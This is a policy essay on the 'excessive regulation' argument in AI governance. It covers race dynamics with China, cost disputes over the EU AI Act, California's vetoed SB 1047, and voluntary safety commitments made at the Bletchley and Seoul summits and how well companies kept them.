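Every team in the model suffers fully from a disaster, whoever causes it, yet teams still take the risk. A race can therefore erode safety even if no company is passing harm on to outsiders. Knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. If all teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to full safety, because any more caution would let the second team overtake it. For two fully hostile teams with μ at 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

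A minimum safety level for every team would lower all their scores equally and remove the reason to skimp on safety, but a minimum for only one team could let a less careful rival win. The claim that a country shouldn't regulate its own developers alone rests on this reasoning. However, the model isn't based on data, and it assumes that one team wins everything at a single moment.

Competition can instead increase spending on safety when accidents cost companies money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing businesses that build on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. Safety therefore lowers an agency's costs and helps it compete, so the agencies together spend more on it than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider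 may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for the agencies has no effect if they would exceed it anyway. A higher minimum raises spending, and the provider never responds by spending less. A minimum for the provider, however, can leave total safety unchanged. To use invented numbers, suppose agencies want 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 30, so each agency adds 70. If a law makes the provider supply 60, each agency adds only 40 and the total is still 100. This saves money, because one company's work replaces the same work at many, but customers are no safer. Only a requirement above 100 would increase the total.

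Tsoy finds that strict rules cut profits and can end the business altogether. Agencies may stop using the language model if meeting their own duties under the rules costs more than the model saves them. The provider leaves if the fees it can charge no longer cover its costs, including the required safety work. Fines for accidents also raise safety spending and lower profits, while subsidies raise both at the taxpayer's expense.

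This supports the excessive regulation argument against very strict rules, but not against moderate ones. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, however, weak safety rules could backfire, which Tsoy attributes to that model's simpler treatment of costs and competition. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. That exclusion matters for frontier AI laws because a company might not survive to pay for a catastrophe.

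### The race with China

The rivalry with China is more like the race between hostile teams than the market for travel chatbots. Abiri gives three premises for dropping safety rules to win that rivalry: that a lead would last, that the rules cause a real slowdown, and that dropping them would bring a net gain in security. The evidence on these premises is mixed.

Those who expect a lasting American lead point to the cost of data centers, American limits on chip exports, and the difficulty of switching to another company's models. Abiri replies that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and still saw its lead shrink. Newer figures partly support him. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March, although private investment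 in the United States was more than 20 times what China disclosed. According to the index, the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China has dozens of strong developers against three American leaders, so holding back one Chinese developer would not secure the American lead.

Test scores alone are a poor measure of the gap between American and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence found that a Chinese model trailed US rivals by 3 percent on the LiveBench test after a September 2026 release, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But in late November the best American model scored 65 on another index and the best Chinese model 47, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

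Estimates in months are easier to compare:

| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese open models and American frontier models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, a research institute | Best open and best closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 (Chinese) and Claude Opus 5.5 (American) | 6 to 7 months |
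| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier models | About 8 months |

These estimates come from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Epoch AI, Tom's Hardware and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, in that order. Many Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download them. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't tune their models to as easily.

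This evidence suggests a lead of roughly four to nine months. The direction is less clear, since the British institute saw the gap narrowing and the American center saw it widening. Tom's Hardware expects the lead could reach nine months because of tighter controls on Chinese access to chips and new barriers to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. That counts against Abiri's argument that export controls do little to preserve a lead. But both measures hold back the rival, and neither requires the United States to drop safety rules at home.

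Abiri, discussing how much rules slow developers, concedes that badly designed ones can be costly. He cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hit small banks hardest. He contrasts this with IBM's report that common standards for tracking data led to a 58 percent cut in the time it took to clear outside data for use, and with the fall in the FDA's median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 reform. Neither of these two examples closely resembles a frontier AI law. IBM was describing its own internal program, and the FDA became faster at a review it already required, which doesn't show that adding a review saves time.

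How much a safety rule delays a launch depends on the rule. Publishing a safety plan need not cause any delay, but a mandatory review as long as Baidu's could use up most of the American lead.

According to an old argument in international relations, leadership brings security because weaker countries would be foolish to attack a country with overwhelming power. Abiri objects that AI spreads too fast for this to work. Rivals can copy, steal or download what the leader builds, so a rushed and poorly protected model may strengthen them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report of a Chinese open model turning security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Dangerous abilities do become widely available within months of reaching the frontier, but in those months defenders can use the best models to find and repair weaknesses first.

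People who think a short lead matters can accept nearly all of these figures. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to a strong Chinese release by arguing that the United States could not risk slowing down through excessive regulation, NDTV reported. Each month of delay matters more when the lead is narrow, so Abiri's evidence against racing can also support it. A few months would matter even more if AI speeds up AI research, because the leader could then pull further ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say that their models already speed up their own work, according to The Decoder. Abiri answers that early rules on chemical weapons and biotechnology gave the countries that followed them a lasting advantage. That comparison is weak because a chemical weapon can't help to design a better one, as an AI model might.

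A country can value its lead without opposing safety rules. In the racing model with known capabilities, a larger lead allows the front-runner to be careful. A country six months ahead could spend two months testing a model and still release it first. The total delay depends on how the rule works. If developers can train the next model while officials test the current one, each release comes two months later than it otherwise would, but the delays don't add up. If developers have to stop and wait every time, three models would use up the whole lead.

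## 2021 to 2024: the EU AI Act and California's vetoed safety bill

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any country had tried to regulate AI across its whole economy. Three years later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much narrower bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Opponents argued that each would drive AI companies away. The EU adopted the AI Act after softening some of the act's requirements, while Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

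### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The Act mostly sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as subliminal manipulation and social scoring. It treats others as high-risk, including AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI in policing, border control and critical infrastructure. For some other uses it requires only disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. It places no new duties on most remaining systems.

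The draft AI Act places most of its burden on high-risk systems. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), a critical summary of the draft, lists requirements for good training data, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. A company also has to run a quality management system, which is a documented set of procedures for designing and checking its products. Before selling a high-risk system, the company has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. The draft set fines of up to €30 million or 6 percent of a company's yearly turnover.

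### Where the €31 billion came from

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission had paid for, estimated what the requirements would cost. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) took an imaginary AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and listed the tasks that each requirement would create. They multiplied the hours by an hourly wage of €32, then added €12,800 a year for extra staff, €5,000 for security testing and €500 for data. The total came to €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the system's development cost.

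In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF think tank, used the study to produce a much more alarming estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the center had "grossly exaggerated" the cost. It thought Mueller had probably applied the 17 percent to all AI investment in Europe, although the main duties covered only high-risk systems.

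The arithmetic supports that guess. The totals below are sums of the study's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025, using the faster of its two growth forecasts. The third row applies a share that Mueller later defended.

| Who pays | Discount for work companies would do anyway? | Five-year cost in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Every AI system | No | €31.3 billion |
| Every AI system | Yes | €24.2 billion |
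| 35 percent of systems | Yes | €8.5 billion |
| 10 percent of systems | Yes | €2.4 billion |

The discount matters much less than the share of systems that count as high-risk, which Mueller agreed was decisive. He told Tech Monitor that the sectors on the high-risk list made up 35 percent of the European economy, and that the Commission had chosen 10 percent arbitrarily. CEPS answered that the draft listed only particular uses within those sectors. In education, it covered AI that grades students or decides admissions, but not every program a school might buy. Even at 35 percent, the cost would be about a quarter of Mueller's headline figure, or about a third without the discount.

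The 10 percent was still an assumption, and Renda and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew the real share. Of 408 position papers that companies and other groups had sent to the Commission about its earlier plans, at least 74 had called the definition of high risk unclear or in need of improvement, and 46 had mentioned compliance costs.

The lower estimate also left out some costs. The study excluded outside lawyers and consultants, and it put no figure on entering the market later, which it called a major opportunity cost. Most experts at a workshop held for the study thought that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists. The study's €2.4 billion also excludes certification, which would bring the total to €4.4 billion by the study's own figures.

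Both estimates were wrong about timing. The study assumed the law would take effect in 2022. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its provisions were to apply two years later. Companies could therefore have incurred most of either sum by 2025 only by preparing early.

### A better case about small firms

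Mueller's claim about small companies had better support. He put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm with one high-risk product at up to €400,000. CEPS traced this to two figures in its study: up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and certify a product, and €71,400 a year to maintain the system. Both came from an expert on medical software who assumed a company with 100 employees and no such system. A Commission official called that a truly exceptional case, because most of the companies affected already had to meet product safety laws.

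But by the study's own formula, the cost would fall more heavily on small companies. Renda and colleagues treated about half of the set-up costs and all of the yearly running costs as the same for any firm with up to 100 employees. On their lower figures, a company with no quality system would pay about €264,000 in the first year if it had 100 employees (€2,600 per employee) and about €177,000 if it had ten (€17,700 per employee). Some interviewees said they might avoid regulated products altogether. Mueller argued that if established companies already had quality systems, the Act would protect them from newcomers. The Commission replied by pointing to public support programs for new companies, which more or less conceded the problem.

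The final Act makes several concessions to small firms, including lower caps on their fines. It also requires every member state to provide a regulatory sandbox. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) that sandboxes turn the Act's burdens into advantages, since officials help companies work out what the law requires and do not fine those that follow the agreed plan. The British evidence on financial start-ups gives this some support. However, a sandbox has room for only some companies, and the others still have to build a quality system.

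### The fight over general-purpose models

The 2021 draft regulated AI by use, so it hardly dealt with general-purpose models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the European Parliament wanted to impose duties on the developers of such models as well. By autumn 2023, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states were moving toward a tiered system, with stricter duties for more powerful models.

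In November, France, Germany and Italy turned against it. Parliament's representatives ended a meeting early when they heard the objections. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said he left the room thinking the Act had a 0 to 10 percent chance of passing, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two companies trying to compete with OpenAI, were behind much of the resistance. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* reported that they feared "excessive regulation" of their models.

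Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) reported that the three governments had proposed an alternative in a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and argued that the Act should regulate the application of AI and "not the technology as such". Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) added that there would be no sanctions at first. Without sanctions, the "mandatory" codes would have been close to voluntary commitments.

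The competitive argument for this was weaker than it looked. American developers would have had to meet the same duties to sell in Europe, so the Act could have disadvantaged Mistral mainly through fixed costs, which the tiers would have reduced, or in markets outside Europe. Regulating only applications would also have moved work onto businesses that build products from someone else's model. Many of those are small European companies, and they usually can't inspect how the developer trained the model or fix a fault inside it.

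The Commission then proposed a text that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from some of these requirements.

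The stricter tier covers models that pose systemic risk, mainly those above the threshold of 10^25 operations. Their developers also have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. At the end of 2023, GPT-4 and very few other models were probably above the threshold, and Mistral's were far below it. The Commission can adjust the threshold and can add a model that is below it.

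The Act includes the codes the three governments wanted, but its duties are binding. A developer can follow a code of practice to show that it complies, and can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching the duties.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, two months after the European deal. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.

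Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down quickly, write and follow a safety plan, and publish a redacted version of the plan. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo a yearly third-party audit. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and made large data centers check who was renting enough computing power to train a covered model.

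OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was likely to be covered by the bill. Anthropic asked for changes in July and told Newsom in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

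### Checking the objections against the final text

The final text of SB 1047 does not support the claim that it would crush start-ups. Amendments had added the $100 million minimum cost, which a state agency could not have lowered, although it could have changed the computation threshold from 2027. A start-up that adapted someone else's covered model would have been responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly if developers had raised prices or stopped releasing models that smaller companies relied on.

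Critics pointed out that the developer of an open model can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The bill's final text limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. But the developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model would not cause critical harm, and to test for that risk before release. This is harder for an open model, because anyone can try to strip out its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it afterward.

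The bill would have put more legal risk on developers of very large open models than on their closed rivals, as critics feared. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether those models are more dangerous once released. The bill's definition of a modified version was also badly drafted and, read literally, might have excluded versions fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Few developers faced these issues in 2024, since training Meta's largest open model had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under the bill's threshold.

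Opponents warned that developers would be liable for whatever criminals did with their models. The final bill required reasonable care, after amendments replaced a stricter requirement to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener) SJUD Analysis* noted that California law already made people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

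Only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the safety duties. The main fines would have applied if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which had no such cap, so a developer that had been careless before a catastrophe could have faced financial ruin. But developers already faced much of that risk under ordinary negligence law.

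Some amendments made the bill stricter for developers. An early version let them decide, before training, that a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", which a California State Assembly committee proposed removing. The committee also suggested starting audits in 2028, and the final bill moved them up to 2026. In developers' favor, legislators dropped a proposed agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges for false statements about safety, though they kept a smaller board to approve the thresholds and audit rules.

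### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

The Assembly passed the bill in late August with 48 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His reasons differed from most of the companies' objections, and he did not mention start-ups, open models or liability in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

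His first reason was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". This is an argument for regulating more models. It has some merit, because a cheap model trained on biological data could be dangerous and the bill would not have covered it. But the $100 million minimum also protected start-ups, which would have objected much more strongly to a law without it. A gap in the bill's coverage also doesn't show that its duties were wrong for the models it did cover.

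Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. France, Germany and Italy had made nearly the same argument for regulating applications. That argument works well for a hiring tool, whose harm depends on the employer's decisions, but less well for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because that person won't disclose the use. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state could not enforce limits on use once developers had built an unsafe system. The bill also banned release only when a model posed a risk of critical harm, so a model without that risk could have performed basic functions freely, although its developer would still have had to do the testing and paperwork.

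Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. Evidence on catastrophic risk was thin in 2024, but he did not say how much would be enough, and a standard with no threshold can justify waiting indefinitely. He did ask a group of experts for advice, which led to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in 2025.

The excessive regulation argument appears only briefly in the veto message, where Newsom warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". It may have mattered more to him than this brief mention suggests. Less than two weeks earlier, he had told a technology conference that the bill could have a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. He also opened the veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

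### What the argument changed

After the veto, Wiener complained that companies building an extremely powerful technology "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. European policymakers, however, had imposed some binding restrictions. Any model large enough for SB 1047 to cover was also well above the EU's threshold, so a developer that wanted to sell it in Europe would still have to meet many similar duties.

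| | EU AI Act, stricter tier | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations, plus a $100 million cost |
| Testing for serious risks | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly third-party audit | No | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | No | Yes, for copies the developer controls |
| Largest fine on a developer | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations |

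In response to the argument, EU lawmakers lightened the duties on general-purpose models and gave companies a code they could use to meet them. The duties and fines remained, as did the high-risk rules on which the €31 billion estimate was based, though the EU later postponed those rules. The three governments had a strong reason to settle, since rejecting one chapter could have defeated a law they mostly wanted and had spent more than two years negotiating.

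A California governor can't remove one section from a policy bill, so Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as a whole. His veto also discarded the amendments that had addressed many of the companies' complaints. In 2025 he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, a lighter law that left out the audits, the shutdown duty and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

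## 2023 and 2024: the Bletchley and Seoul summits and the promises companies made

While European lawmakers argued over general-purpose models, many of the people building those models warned that they could be extremely dangerous. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Bengio and Musk signed it, but the leading developers did not pause. In May Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

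The May statement did not propose any action. Over the following year, governments turned the warnings into a series of promises, nearly all voluntary.

### The White House commitments

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21 those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, agreed to eight commitments, according to a White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

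The companies promised to let testers inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), and to share information about risks. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, publish each model's abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

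Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that the companies also left open who would audit them or hold them accountable. The White House called the promises "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) has the full text.

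### The reporting duty in Biden's order

Biden went further on October 30, 2023, with an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that he relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defense. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations also had to report their training plans and how they protected the models' weights. Probably no model had crossed that threshold yet.

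This was the only reporting the order required from developers of frontier models. They had to hand over their test results, but the order set no score that a model had to reach and gave officials no power to stop a release. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models (Federal Register, 2023), but that requirement could take effect only through a further regulation.

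The duty in Biden's executive order involved little paperwork compared with what SB 1047 would later have required, and one line of criticism concerned its legal basis instead. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, stressed that Biden had based it on a Cold War law about national defense. Because the duty rested on an executive order, the next president could also cancel it without asking Congress. Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, so they remained in place, though no court could enforce them.

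### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Two days after Biden signed his order, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration. The United States and China both signed, which is rare for a text about a technology they are competing over.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and they mentioned both misuse and loss of control. Governments that disagreed about much of AI policy had now accepted in writing that the danger might be real.

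The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration accepted no duty to act on frontier risks. They "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans. Their firmest commitment on frontier risks is to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide whether any action is appropriate. The text also reflects the excessive regulation argument, since the signatories agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governing AI. The only thing they scheduled was another meeting in 2024. Some of the 29 signatories would probably have refused to sign a stricter text.

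The summit did lead to new institutions. Britain set up a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, and the United States announced its own during the meeting, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* reported that ten countries and the EU agreed at the next summit, in Seoul, to link such institutes in an international network.

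The institutes had expertise but no legal right to examine a model. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let their systems be tested before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The developers faced no penalty for the delay. Access later improved, but it still depends on voluntary agreements with each company.

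The Bletchley governments also commissioned a regular review of the science, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio. The first edition appeared a week before the February 2025 Paris summit (CSIS, *France's AI Action Summit*), and the second appeared a year later. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The experts had full control over the content.

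The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*. That probably helps keep so many governments involved, but it also lets a government accept every finding and change nothing. Still, the report gives legislators much more of the evidence Newsom asked for when he vetoed SB 1047.

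### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised more than governments did. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, but China's did not, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On severe risks, governments only "set the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

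Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the main American developers, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would manage severe risks, before the French summit in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the eight clauses:

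| Clause | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain them, and check whether a model has crossed them |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds |
| IV | Follow a set process if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it |
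| V | Keep improving its tests, thresholds and safeguards |
| VI | Keep to clauses I to V, and assign people and resources to the work |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the promises, unless that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking its work |

Clause IV is the strongest promise AI companies made in this period, because a company that kept it would give up a valuable model without any regulator telling it to. But how much it restricts a company depends on clause II, under which the company chooses the threshold, tests its own model against it and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Governments have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate".

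The wording of a threshold can matter as much as how high it is set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes the frameworks that companies later published. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that could give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on how far its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model might not count as uniquely enabling one, but OpenAI's comparison with 2021 would still apply.

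The companies' introduction to the list also allows their approaches to all eight clauses to "evolve in the future", as long as they explain the changes publicly. Read literally, this would let a company drop even clause IV by announcing and explaining its decision.

Clause IV of the Seoul commitments resembles the release ban in SB 1047, yet OpenAI and Meta signed the commitments and opposed the bill in the same year. Those positions are consistent, because the bill had other requirements and many people who support a practice don't want courts to enforce it. But together they suggest that compliance cost was only part of the companies' objection. Under the bill, the legislature would have defined the harm and the attorney general could have sued, whereas the Seoul commitments left both definition and enforcement to the companies.

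### Checking the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights. They applied these questions to all 16 signatories, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

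The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labeling AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
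| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, two different scores for protecting weights. The score is zero in the text, which makes the average 17 percent, and full marks in the detailed score sheet, which makes it 23 percent. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

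The labeling score is too generous because the half of the companies that made no audio or image models received the points anyway. A company with 11 of 30 points, four of them for labeling, earned only 7 of the 26 points that applied to it, or 27 percent rather than 37. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

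The audit is harsh in other ways. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, and the company may still have kept its promise. This matters most for model weights, because describing the defenses in detail would help thieves. It matters less for red-teaming, where a company could say what it had tested without giving much away. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the risks on the White House list.

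The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies do that to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing practices better. An audit comparing each company's behavior before and after it signed would be more informative, but doing one properly would require access to internal records.

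### The frameworks promised at Seoul

Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025, making 20. Publishing a framework is the easiest of the commitments to check, but by METR's count only 12 of the 20 had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM has summarized its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices, but METR counts neither.

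Fewer still had written down how they would keep clause IV's promise not to "develop or deploy" an intolerably dangerous model. By METR's count, nine frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, have both. So fewer than a third of the companies that made the promise at Seoul had a published policy for stopping at both stages.

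Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. These scores are much lower than the 53 percent for the White House promises, mainly because Stelling and colleagues compared young policies with the practices of industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, a standard no company had promised to meet.

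It is fairer to compare each company with what other AI companies already do. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The study grades documents rather than behavior, so a careful company might score poorly. For anyone hoping to enforce these promises, its most useful finding is that most companies say they "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate". An outsider can't show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Every company also scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept.

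Promises without deadlines cause similar arguments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. In an open letter that August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them. Clause VII has no deadline, so it is hard to say that Google broke it. But a report published after millions of people have started using a model can't help anyone decide whether to release it.

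### When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, before either summit. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on February 24, 2026.

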